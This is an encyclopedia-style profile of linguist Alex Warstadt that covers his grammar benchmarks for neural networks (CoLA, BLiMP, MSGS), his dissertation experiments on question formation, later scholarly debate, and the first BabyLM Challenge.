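# Alex Warstadt: a career studying how language models learn grammar from limited data

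## Education and the first grammar tests for neural networks, to 2020

Alex Warstadt is a computational linguist who studies what neural networks can learn about grammar and how much text they need to learn it. He earned his doctorate at New York University (NYU), worked as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zürich, and is now an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego. His best-known works are two tests of grammatical knowledge, CoLA and BLiMP, and the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on no more words than a child hears.

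Warstadt first trained in theoretical linguistics. According to his website, he took BAs in linguistics and music theory at Brown University and wrote a thesis under Pauline Jacobson on coordination in combinatory categorial grammar. Categorial grammars put most of the grammar into the dictionary. Each word has a type that determines what it can combine with, and a few general rules combine the words. Coordination, the joining of phrases with "and", is a standard test for these grammars. English speakers say "Bill cooked and Mary ate the beans", although "Mary ate" is not a unit in older theories of phrase structure.

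He then did a PhD in linguistics at NYU under Sam Bowman, who works on natural language processing. He was also affiliated with Tal Linzen's lab. In 2016, Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg had tested whether neural networks get subject–verb agreement right. Warstadt's dissertation argued that neural networks can serve as models of how people acquire language. The tests described here came before the dissertation and gave him a way to measure how much grammar a network had learned.

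### Language models and grammatical judgments

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text. Given the start of a sentence, it outputs a probability for every word that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of each word in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Engineers usually start with general training on unlabelled text, called pretraining, and then fine-tune the network on labelled examples of a single task, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative.

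Linguists who study syntax rely mainly on acceptability judgments, in which speakers say whether a sentence sounds well formed. English speakers accept "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and reject "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?", though nobody taught them the difference. Two such sentences form a minimal pair, meaning that one is acceptable, the other is not, and they differ only in whether they follow the rule being tested.

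An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data. Suppose a learner has heard "the cats sleep" and "the cat sleeps". The learner could conclude that a verb agrees with its subject, or that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. "The sisters who met Cheryl bake" separates the two rules, because the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. Linguists have long disputed how much of the human bias is innate. Training a neural network with no built-in grammar is one way to test how much grammar a learner can pick up from text alone.

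### CoLA

*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications. These include undergraduate textbooks, Beth Levin's 1993 reference work on verbs and John Ross's 1967 dissertation on the limits of question formation. Most of the acceptability labels are the original authors' judgments. The compilers left out four kinds of bad example: sentences that are odd only in light of world knowledge, sentences that merely cannot have an intended meaning, violations of schoolroom rules such as the ban on final prepositions, and sentences with invented words.

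The task is to read one sentence and label it acceptable or unacceptable. Since 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable, a program that always answered "acceptable" would look respectable on plain accuracy. CoLA therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which for true and false positives and negatives (TP, FP, TN, FN) is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

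It runs from −1 to 1, and labels unrelated to the truth score about 0 however lopsided the classes are.

In the best of the 2018 baselines, a large network first learned to distinguish real sentences in the British National Corpus from fakes, which were either scrambled sentences or the output of a language model. A small classifier on top of this network then learned the CoLA labels. The model reached a correlation of 0.341 on sentences from the same publications as its training data and 0.281 on sentences from six publications it had never seen. Five linguistics PhD students who judged 200 of the sentences averaged 0.644 and 0.738 on the two sets. The students' majority verdict contradicted 13% of the published labels. Warstadt and colleagues attributed these disagreements to scanning errors, missing context and differences of dialect.

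The baselines had learned basic word order but did poorly on questions, where a word at the front depends on a gap several words later. In a choice that foreshadows Warstadt's later work, the team limited the large networks to between 100 and 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. This is within a factor of ten of what a human learner hears, and the limit was meant to avoid giving the networks an unfair advantage.

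CoLA became widely known as part of GLUE, a 2018 collection of language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard. By 2019, classifiers built on BERT, a Google network pretrained to fill in missing words, had come close to human performance on CoLA. This success was hard to interpret because a fine-tuned classifier's score may come from pretraining or from the labelled examples. The 2018 experiments partly resolve this. With 300 labelled sentences, the classifier learned much of what it could learn from all 8,551 in the training set, which suggests that the labels mostly taught it to use grammatical information it already had.

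### Five ways to test one piece of grammar

*Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (Warstadt, Cao and colleagues, 2019) came out of a spring 2019 seminar at NYU on how much conclusions about a model depend on the way it is tested. The paper focuses on one feature of English, the negative polarity items "any" and "ever". These words need a licensor, typically a negation, and must fall within its scope, the part of the sentence it governs. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is acceptable. "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not, because it has no licensor. "Any cookies haven't been eaten" is also unacceptable, because "any" lies outside the scope of the negation.

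The team generated 136,000 sentences covering nine licensing environments, including negation, questions, conditionals and "only". In nearly every environment, they independently varied whether the licensor was present, whether the polarity item was present, and whether the item was in the licensor's scope. They then tested BERT in five ways.

- In acceptability classification, a fine-tuned BERT labelled single sentences. Trained and tested on the same environment, it scored a perfect correlation of 1.0. With one environment held out of training, it stayed above 0.9 on conditionals and ordinary negation and fell to 0.58 on simple questions.
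- The absolute minimal-pair test counted a pair as correct only if the classifier labelled both sentences correctly. BERT did almost perfectly when the two sentences differed in the polarity item, and less well when they differed in licensor or scope.
- The gradient minimal-pair test asked only that the acceptable sentence get the higher score. BERT was nearly perfect almost everywhere.
- The cloze test used no grammatical labels at all. BERT filled a blank, and the team checked whether the word from the acceptable sentence was the likelier one. Accuracy ran from 76% to 93% across environments when the blank was the polarity item, and varied far more when it was the licensor.
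- In probing, small classifiers tried to read grammatical facts off BERT's internal representations. They found the presence of a licensor with ease, but detected scope unreliably.

A researcher who ran only the gradient test would have concluded that BERT had mastered the phenomenon. A crude baseline that ignored word order identified licensors just as well in the probing test, so success there doesn't require knowledge of syntax. Warstadt and colleagues recommended using several methods together, because a high score may hide differences that a harder test would reveal, and a low score may reflect the difficulty of the task. This caution applies to BLiMP, which came next and relies on a relative comparison, the more lenient kind of test.

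### BLiMP

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues built *BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, to test language models on a broad range of English grammar without fine-tuning. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped under 12 phenomena. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items annotated for grammatical and semantic properties. The two sentences in a pair contain the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one. Some pairs test which nouns a verb can take ("Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" against "Rose wasn't boasting Mark"). Others test polarity items ("The truck has clearly tipped over" against "The truck has ever tipped over") or islands, the parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move ("Which bikes is John fixing?" against "Which is John fixing bikes?").

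To check the labels, the team had 20 crowd workers choose the better sentence in five pairs from each set. The majority agreed with the intended label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual workers agreed 88.6% of the time. The team dropped two further sets that failed this check.

Scoring takes the logarithm of each word's probability given the words before it and adds these up over the sentence. The model gets the pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher sum. Here is a pair from the paper with invented figures (natural logarithms):

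| Sentence | The | cats | annoy/annoys | Tim | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cats annoy Tim | −2.0 | −7.0 | −8.5 | −9.0 | −26.5 |
| The cats annoys Tim | −2.0 | −7.0 | −11.0 | −8.8 | −28.8 |

The difference of 2.3 makes the first sentence about ten times as probable, so the model scores a point. But the comparison includes every word, even those after the error. If "Tim" had scored −6.0 after "annoys", the second sum would have been −26.0 and the model would have failed, despite giving the right verb a higher probability. Warstadt and colleagues compared this method with two that evaluate only the critical word. The methods broadly agreed when averaged over many sets, but sometimes disagreed for particular models and phenomena.

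The scores in the original paper are out of date, but they show what was difficult for models at the time. The 5-gram model uses counts of five-word sequences, the LSTM is an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, and Transformer-XL and GPT-2 use the transformer design also used in current models.

| Accuracy (%) | Overall | Subject–verb agreement | Argument structure | Polarity items | Islands |
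|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 61.2 | 60.3 | 71.9 | 45.5 | 57.2 |
| LSTM | 69.8 | 80.1 | 73.2 | 51.7 | 46.6 |
| Transformer-XL | 69.6 | 76.0 | 69.5 | 55.2 | 48.4 |
| GPT-2 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| Individual humans | 88.6 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 | 84.9 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-2 was close to human accuracy on agreement but well short of it on islands. Its performance on agreement was also less reliable than it appears in the table, since accuracy dropped by 22 points when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb.

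The team also retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on samples of different sizes, from 125,000 to 64 million tokens. Scores on agreement rose quickly with more text, but scores on polarity items and islands barely rose. By extending the trend lines, the team estimated that these models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest phenomena. That estimate looks much too pessimistic given their own results. The LSTM's island score rose by about 0.4 points with each doubling of the data. At that rate, it would reach about 49% with 8 billion tokens, the team's estimate of the size of GPT-2's training text, but GPT-2 scored 70.6%. The two models differ in design as well as in data, so the gap doesn't show that the extra text caused the improvement.

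### Scores in 2026

Six years on, models' scores on BLiMP depend heavily on the testing method. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) used the original method to score seven open models without instruction tuning, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 4 31B. The models averaged 79.7%, slightly below GPT-2's earlier score. Models trained on roughly 100 million words for the BabyLM Challenge, which uses BLiMP as one of its main tests, do about as well. In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) report that the best score on the challenge's leaderboard in May 2026 was 80.75%.

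Language models do better on minimal pairs when they are asked about the sentences in words than when they are scored by the probability they assign to each sentence. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) took the 348 pairs for which individual human judgments exist and asked three commercial models to pick the more natural sentence. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of the pairs, a little more often than a panel of five people did. Ten smaller open models, scored by probability on the same pairs, got between 66 and 83%. Part of that gap is due to model size, but White and Arase found a similar gap within a single model. On their regenerated version of BLiMP, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B scored 58.9% by sentence probability and 88.3% when asked whether each sentence was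 acceptable, yes or no. Low scores by sentence probability therefore do not show that today's large models lack the grammar being tested.

The models' high scores also include agreement with some doubtful labels. On 19 of the 348 pairs, at least half the human judges did not agree with BLiMP's label. In one of these pairs, BLiMP labels "James is pleasant to flee from" as better than "James is apt to flee from", but the judges split evenly. A single human judge caught 47% of the doubtful pairs, while the three models, making the same forced choice, caught between 9 and 20%, so the models follow the linguists' labels more closely than ordinary speakers do. Tang and Qu conclude that language models should not replace people in checking new benchmarks of this kind.

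### Versions in other languages

*BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) lists counterparts of BLiMP for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and Italian, and adds one for Romanian. The first Chinese version, CLiMP, stayed close to the original, with 16 sets of 1,000 pairs built on a translation of BLiMP's vocabulary (*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, 2024). Later teams have tended to start from the target language. Romanian, for example, requires a double negative where standard English forbids it, so "Nobody came" is "Nimeni nu a venit", literally "nobody not has come". Translating the English pairs would not test that rule. The Romanian set covers 50 phenomena, with 493 hand-written pairs, each judged by at least 50 native speakers, and 5,942 more that a language model drafted and people checked.

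Benchmarks that cover many languages have usually tested fewer kinds of grammar. MultiBLiMP spans 101 languages but tests only agreement, with pairs derived automatically from grammatically annotated text. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) did the same for polarity items in 33 languages, partly because BLiMP's own polarity sets test only the word "ever". Twelve multilingual models scored between 98 and 99% on the English pairs and averaged 89% on the Dutch ones. GPT-2 had scored 78.9% on BLiMP's polarity sets. CoLA has also led to similar datasets in other languages. *JCoLA* (Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki, 2023) contains 10,020 labelled Japanese sentences from the linguistics literature, and a Quebec French corpus contains more than 25,000.

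### Do such tests measure grammar?

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often yield sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Critics have also questioned using sentence probability to measure grammatical knowledge, because probability also depends on a sentence's length, the rarity of its words and the likelihood of the scene it describes.

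The usual defence is that linguists use the same kind of test. Warstadt and colleagues noted in the CoLA paper that a forced choice between the two sentences in a minimal pair is a standard way to check whether published judgments in syntax can be replicated. BLiMP's human validators made the same kind of forced choice. Pairing also removes much of the noise, because an implausible scene is equally implausible in both sentences. White and Arase's experiment supports this point. They rebuilt all 67 sets with increasingly rare words, until 86% of the local word combinations they checked, such as a verb with its object, did not occur in a large corpus of American English. Average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points between their most common and rarest vocabularies. The losses were concentrated where the contrast depends on knowing a particular word, such as whether an unusual verb can be made passive.

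The defence justifies the form of the test better than the conclusions people draw from it. Speakers in a forced-choice experiment answer a question about the sentences. Probability scoring involves no such question, which is why its results can differ so widely from those of prompting. Statistical corrections help account for sentence length and word frequency. One used by Popa and colleagues, the syntactic log-odds ratio, takes a sentence's log-probability, subtracts the log-probability its words would have if each occurred independently, and divides the result by the sentence's length. The CoLA paper also points out that most theories of syntax predict whether a sentence is grammatical, and that a preference between two sentences cannot test that prediction directly.

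BLiMP itself advised against drawing conclusions about any grammatical concept from a single set of sentence pairs. The models it tested mostly succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a necessary gap and failed when it contained a forbidden one, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule linking question words to gaps. The only complaint the defence doesn't address is the lack of structural variety. Benchmarks built from naturally occurring sentences, like those for polarity items and agreement, answer that complaint better.

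### Implied meaning

Warstadt also helped build IMPPRES, a test of how well models infer what sentences convey beyond their literal content. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) introduced the test. It uses the format of natural language inference, in which a model is given two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The pairs test implicatures, such as the inference from "some guests left" to "not all guests left", and presuppositions, such as the assumption behind "Jo's cat hasn't eaten" that Jo has a cat.

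## The NYU dissertation: how much text grammar learning takes, 2020 to 2022

CoLA, BLiMP and IMPPRES measure what a trained model knows. From 2020, Warstadt studied how much text a model needs to learn it. This question bears on the poverty of the stimulus, an old argument in linguistics that children's input is too limited to explain what they learn unless some of the knowledge is innate. A language model that learned the same grammar from the same amount of language, with no grammar built in, would be evidence against that argument. The leading models of the time were poor evidence because they were trained on roughly a thousand times as much language as a child receives.

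Warstadt and his colleagues therefore trained their own models from scratch, using the design of RoBERTa, a 2019 network closely based on BERT. They trained them on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of English Wikipedia and self-published books. They kept the three best models at each size, named the twelve of them the MiniBERTas, and compared them with the public RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words. One hundred million words is the most a child is likely to hear by early adolescence.

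### Representing a feature and relying on it

A model can represent a grammatical feature, in the sense that a classifier built on it learns to detect the feature, and still not use it when a surface feature fits the data equally well. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a test to distinguish representing a feature from using it. Their Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) has 20 classification tasks with deliberately ambiguous training data. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or whether the sentence has an adjective, with one of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the" or is in title case.

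Here is the pairing of "-ing" with "the", in simplified sentences:

| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cats who eat mice are purring | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | Cats who are eating mice purr | no | no | 0 |
| Test | Cats who eat mice are purring | yes | no | 1 |
| Test | The cats who are eating mice purr | no | yes | 0 |

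During fine-tuning the two features always coincide, so a model can learn either rule and make no mistakes. Each test sentence has only one of the two features, so a model that learned the rule about main verbs gets both test sentences right, and a model that learned to look for "the" gets both wrong. Searching for any "-ing" doesn't help, because every sentence has one. The actual test sentences also follow different templates from the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by recognizing a memorized pattern.

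The score is the Matthews correlation, as in CoLA. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always follows the surface feature. A model that follows the linguistic feature on three-quarters of the sentences in each class scores 0.5.

The team first fine-tuned every model on each feature alone, with unambiguous data, because a preference between two features means little if the model can detect only one of them. Even the small models did nearly perfectly on most features, but models trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and on the difference between "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep". The main analysis left out any model that had failed the relevant check.

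On the ambiguous tasks, the MiniBERTas mostly chose the surface feature, even those trained on a billion words. RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion words, chose the linguistic feature about half the time. The team then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that supported only the linguistic rule, and counted how many it took to change a model's behaviour. It took between 10 and 30 such sentences to switch the billion-word models, and between 30 and 100 to switch the models trained on 10 or 100 million words. The million-word models never switched completely.

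Warstadt and colleagues concluded that models learn linguistic features early but learn to rely on them only after far more text. The order is well supported, but the amount of text needed is less certain. RoBERTa's training text included news and web pages that the MiniBERTas' did not, so the step from 1 to 30 billion words changes both the kind and the quantity of text. The outcome also depended heavily on which surface feature was tested. Few models based their answers on sentence length, while most based them on capitalization.

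### What 100 million words are enough for

The same models served for a broader study, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues' *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), which traced how different abilities grow with the amount of text. The preprint used four kinds of test:

- Probing covered ten kinds of information, including parts of speech, sentence structure and what a pronoun refers to.
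- A second measure used the same tasks but took account of how hard the information was to extract. The team trained a classifier on 0.1% of the labels, counted the cost of its errors on the next portion, retrained it on both, and so on through the data. The total is a number of bits, and it is low when a classifier needs few examples to find the feature.
- BLiMP tested grammatical preferences.
- Fine-tuning on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, tested practical language understanding.

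| Ability | Training text over which most of the improvement came |
|---|---|
| Syntactic features, read off by classifiers | 90% of it by about 10 million words |
| Agreement in BLiMP | 1 to 10 million words |
| Question-word dependencies and islands in BLiMP | 1 to 100 million words |
| Pronouns that require common sense | 1 to 30 billion words |
| SuperGLUE tasks | fastest above 1 billion words, mostly still rising at 30 billion |

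The pronoun task uses sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where working out what "it" refers to takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people get this knowledge mainly from experience rather than language, so a model trained only on text needs much more text to learn it.

Another possible explanation, from MSGS, is that a model may represent a grammatical feature long before using it. The team expected the second measure to confirm this by improving later than the first, but the two curves were nearly identical. They cautioned that the measure may not separate the presence of information from its accessibility. The evidence for a gap between representing a feature and relying on it therefore comes from the MSGS experiments.

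Some evidence suggests that models may not need billions of words. Zhang and colleagues noted that Colin Raffel and colleagues had trained another model, T5, on about 500 million words and matched the SuperGLUE performance of a version trained on 34 billion. Raffel's team gave both versions the same number of training steps, so the smaller text was repeated many times, whereas the MiniBERTas stopped training once they stopped improving. The training procedure may therefore explain part of the apparent need for data.

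On the grammar benchmark BLiMP, models trained on 100 million words came within 9 points of human accuracy, and training on 30 billion words added only 6 more. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote that most linguistic features are learnable from 100 million words. Two years later Warstadt and Bowman applied a stricter standard to the same results, counting a grammatical phenomenon as learned only if a model came within 2 points of human accuracy. By that standard the 100-million-word models had learned at most 2 of BLiMP's 12 phenomena, and RoBERTa had learned 6. The shortfall in models trained on a human-scale amount of text is one sign of the data-efficiency gap, the difference between how much language children need and the much larger amount models are trained on.

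### When a model's success says something about children

In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) set out the conditions under which results from models carry over to people. They begin with the learning scenario, which consists of a learner with its initial biases and an environment, including the amount and kind of input. An advantage is anything in the scenario, innate or environmental, that makes the learner more likely to acquire some piece of knowledge. An ablation study removes one advantage and tests whether the learner still acquires that knowledge.

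Their example is whether learners must hear sentences with three embedded clauses, like "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", to know that "live" would be wrong at the end. Researchers could delete every such sentence from a model's training text, train the model, and test whether it gives "lives" a higher probability than "live". If it does, the model did not need to see such sentences.

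What the result shows about children depends on how their situation differs from the model's. The model has only text, while a child can also see what people are talking about. If the model succeeds without the deleted sentences, this difference strengthens the case that a child could too, as long as seeing the world doesn't make grammar harder to learn. If the model fails, the cause could be either the missing sentences or the missing experience of the world.

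If a model had every advantage of a child and still failed to learn without the deleted sentences, those sentences would look necessary for children too. But it is much easier to cut a model's training text than to give it a body, a home and people to talk to, so successes by models that lack some of a child's advantages are more useful in practice. In a talk that December, *What Neural Networks Can Teach Us About Language Acquisition*, Warstadt (2022) therefore recommended making the model's environment and abilities as rich as possible without exceeding a human's.

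A success of this kind removes the argument that the knowledge must be innate because nobody could learn it. It doesn't show that humans do learn it, because something learnable may still be innate. Warstadt and Bowman point out that a child born with some crucial knowledge would have a head start over one who had to acquire it.

The argument also requires that the model have no greater innate help than a child. Warstadt and Bowman define a learner's innate advantage as the probability that it will end up with an acceptable grammar in a typical environment:

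A(L, H\*) = Σ P(e), summed over all environments e for which L(e) is in H\*.

Here L(e) is the grammar that learner L arrives at in environment e, H\* is the set of grammars that would pass as a native speaker's, and P(e) is how likely that environment is. If there were ten equally likely environments and a learner reached an acceptable grammar in seven of them, its advantage would be 0.7. The definition makes clear what to compare, but Warstadt and Bowman concede that nobody can measure this quantity in humans, and that measuring it in models would mean repeating the whole experiment many times.

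### Forming questions without direct evidence

The sixth chapter of Warstadt's dissertation, *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition* (2022), applies this approach to the most famous case in the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate. English speakers turn "The string quartet he is rehearsing was composed by Mozart" into "Was the string quartet he is rehearsing composed by Mozart?" There are two auxiliary verbs in the sentence, "is" and "was", and the question starts with the second. Two rules compete to explain how English forms questions:

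- Move-Main puts the auxiliary of the main clause at the front.
- Move-First puts the first auxiliary in the sentence at the front. Here it would produce "Is the string quartet he rehearsing was composed by Mozart?", which no English speaker accepts.

Most questions contain only one auxiliary and fit both rules. Direct evidence is input that rules out a wrong rule outright, which here means questions like the one about Mozart. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz claimed in 2002 that about 1% of questions in ordinary text are like this. Julie Legate and Charles Yang put the figure at 0.07%. They compared this with the 1.2% of input that is direct evidence for two other pieces of grammar children master at about the same age, and concluded that children could not learn Move-Main without an innate bias.

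Indirect evidence only makes the right rule more plausible. In much of the rest of English, "the string quartet he is rehearsing" behaves as a unit. A verb agrees with the whole phrase, "it" can replace the phrase, and passive sentences move the phrase in one piece. A learner who has found such units throughout the language has reason to expect them in questions too. Amy Perfors and colleagues made this argument in 2011. Counting sentences in a corpus cannot test the argument, because any real corpus contains some direct evidence, and nobody can remove that evidence from a child's surroundings.

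Warstadt removed sentences that show which verb moves in a question from the training text of language models. An automatic parser analysed each sentence, and a filter deleted those that had either an auxiliary before its subject or a question mark, and also had either several auxiliaries or an embedded clause. In a check against human annotation, the filter caught 99% of the sentences that show which verb moves, but only 51% of the sentences it deleted were of this kind. The filter removed 1.7% of the written training text, which Warstadt replaced with more filtered text.

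He then trained 48 models with the RoBERTa design, using filtered and unfiltered versions of written English and of film and television subtitles, in four sizes from 1 million to 1 billion words. He trained three models for each combination. For comparison, he also trained models that only count five-word sequences. He tested all the models on minimal pairs of questions from eight templates. In four templates both rules produce the right question, and in the other four only Move-Main does. Six of the eight also avoid a flaw that Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues had found in earlier studies, where wrong questions often contain an improbable pair of words, such as "that playing", which a model can detect without having learned either rule.

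Filtering had no effect on BLiMP scores, so it had not damaged the models' grammar in general. On the traditional examples, which contain the giveaway, all the models did better than chance with or without direct evidence, and those trained on at least 100 million words did much better than the word-counting baseline. The templates without the giveaway were harder. Models trained on at least 100 million words did well when both rules gave the same answer, but when only Move-Main was right, many models fell below the baseline. Some got nearly every pair wrong on one template, as a learner following Move-First would. On average, filtering lowered accuracy for the models trained on written text but not for those trained on subtitles.

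Warstadt got the positive result from the best models, picking the billion-word model with the highest BLiMP score in each condition. These models were nearly always above chance on the templates that only Move-Main gets right, and those trained on filtered data did about as well as those trained on unfiltered data. In his 2023 slides, *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt answers the question of whether indirect evidence is enough with "Yes, but only in the best case".

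Some direct evidence got through the filter. Warstadt estimated that about 0.1% of sentences in ordinary text count against Move-First, based on only two examples in his annotated sample. If the filter misses 1% of these sentences, a billion words of text, or about 100 million sentences, would still contain around 1,000 of them. He argued that they cannot explain the models' success, because an unfiltered text of 10 million words contains about as many and the models trained on it did not succeed. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a model trained on only 10 million words may have learned too little other grammar to use the examples it gets.

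By Warstadt and Bowman's own criteria, the experiment doesn't yet tell us much about children. The successful models had ten times as much text as a child hears, an advantage the argument rules out. The models with human-scale data had no clear success, but this means little because they lacked a child's other advantages. One successful model is also enough to show that a rule can be learned, but Legate and Yang wanted to explain why every English-speaking child ends up with Move-Main.

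Later work makes the role of indirect evidence more plausible. Networks trained only to turn statements into questions, on artificial data that fit both rules, had tended to learn Move-First. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data to predict the next word, as language models do, and these models learned the hierarchical rule.

### The dispute over what models can show

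Marco Baroni objected in 2021 that neural networks' own biases are too strong for them to stand in for a learner with few biases. Warstadt and Bowman answer that every learner has biases, and that a suitable model only has to lack the bias under dispute and get no more help from its other biases than a child does. Their evidence for the first condition is that networks trained from scratch on ambiguous questions had not settled on the hierarchical rule. For the second, they offer a thought experiment comparing a newborn with an untrained network. They would expect the newborn to lean more strongly toward the grammars found in human languages.

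That comparison is wrong because showing that children could do without a hierarchical bias requires comparing the network with an imaginary newborn who lacks it. Such a child might well start with less than the network. Baroni's objection therefore still applies to claims about innate advantages, though it matters less for experiments that change only the input.

Gabe Dupre's objection, also from 2021, relies on the distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, what the speaker says and does, including slips. Language models learn to imitate performance, so Dupre doubts that they can help decide between theories of competence. Warstadt and Bowman largely agree, but they note that Dupre accepts that models may help explain how people acquire competence. Their experiments need only that possibility, because whether a model can learn to reject a Move-First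 question without direct evidence is a question about learning and doesn't depend on which theory of syntax is right.

The broadest version of the dispute appeared in 2026 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long articles with responses from other researchers. Futrell and Mahowald argued in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026) that language models cannot replace linguistic theory but show that a system can learn language without grammar built in. Among the 25 commentaries, Lupyan went further in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), calling for linguists to abandon some long-held ideas about how to evaluate knowledge of language. Bolhuis and colleagues dismissed the models as useless for linguistics, arguing that they compute probabilities over strings of words while the human mind builds hierarchical structures.

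In their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald point out that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical, and that children also have to work from strings of sounds. Their position on innateness is close to Warstadt's. They write that the models' success leaves room for innate biases but counts against the idea that these must be rigid and specific to language. They also say it would be informative if some structures turned out to be unlearnable from human-scale data. By Warstadt and Bowman's reasoning, such a failure would be hard to interpret until models also had something like a child's senses and conversations.

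Several commentators objected that models are too unlike people to be informative if they learn "impossible" languages as easily as English. These are invented languages with rules that no human language follows, such as rules that count words. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments, in which both took part, where every such language tested was harder for models to learn than English. The objection has little force for the poverty of the stimulus in any case. A learner that could master many inhuman languages and still picked the right rule for English would be better evidence that the rule is learnable, since its own biases would explain less of the success. It would not explain why human languages lack rules like those in the invented languages.

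Lidz and Howitt raise the objection most relevant to Warstadt's work in *LLMs are not children*, where they argue that the models explain the course of child language acquisition less well than formal linguistic theory does. Warstadt's own results lend this some support. His 2023 slides cite a 1987 study by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama as evidence that children never consider a rule like Move-First, but many of his models behaved as if they followed it part of the time. In MSGS, the models favoured surface features even after a billion words. These differences don't undermine a demonstration that a rule is learnable, because that concerns only what the learner eventually learns. But a theory of how children learn also has to explain why they don't make the models' mistakes along the way.

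## ETH Zürich and the BabyLM Challenge, 2022 to 2026

Warstadt's dissertation work had documented a data-efficiency gap that few researchers were trying to close. He took up the problem as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zürich. Ryan Cotterell's research group there, Rycolab, lists him as a fellow also affiliated with Mrinmaya Sachan's lab. He listed ETH as his affiliation on papers between January 2023 and December 2024, and UC San Diego by November 2025.

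Warstadt and his colleagues announced the BabyLM Challenge in December 2022 at CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning. He had conceived it with Leshem Choshen of IBM Research. The other main organizers were Ethan Wilcox, Aaron Mueller and Chengxu Zhuang, and Adina Williams, Tal Linzen and Cotterell advised them. Warstadt compiled the training text and wrote some of the tests, Mueller built the testing software, and Zhuang trained the baseline models that entrants had to beat.

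The challenge's engineering aim was to find better ways to train language models on little text. Universities can afford to experiment with small models, and the resulting methods might later help large models or languages with few written records. The scientific aim was to produce better models for experiments like those in the dissertation.

### The word budget and the training text

Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) based the word limit in *Call for Papers* on a study of all-day recordings, which found that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. That makes 24 to 84 million words over 12 years, which they rounded up to 100 million.

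The first round had three tracks. Strict allowed only the organizers' 100 million words of text, and Strict-Small allowed only a 10-million-word sample of it, about as much as a child hears in the first two to five years. The Loose track had the same 100-million-word limit as Strict, but entrants could choose their own text and add unlimited images, audio or other non-language material. Entrants could train their models on the text as many times as they liked. The organizers allowed this because networks need several passes to learn from so little text, and they added that people also revisit in memory what they have heard.

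About 56% of the training text is transcribed or scripted speech, a much larger share than in ordinary training data. Most of this speech comes from subtitles. Film subtitles make up 31% of the whole text and those of educational videos 11%. Only 4.2 million of the 98 million words, roughly 5%, are speech addressed to children. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) explains that fewer than 10 million words of such transcripts were available, and that the amount of speech addressed to children varies by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups. Children's books, the educational videos and Simple English Wikipedia bring the share of text intended or suitable for children to about 40%.

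### The 2023 results

The first round drew 31 papers and 162 models, all from universities and independent research institutions. Strict-Small, the track that required the least computing power, received 118 of the models. The New York Times had covered the challenge in May 2023, while entrants were still training their models.

BLiMP and a new supplement to it made up half of the score. The supplement covers dialogue and questions, including the question-formation pairs from Warstadt's dissertation. Language-understanding tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE counted for 30%, and MSGS, which tests whether a model prefers linguistic rules to surface ones, counted for 20%. The organizers kept the supplement and MSGS secret until two weeks before the results were due, to stop entrants from tuning their models to the tests.

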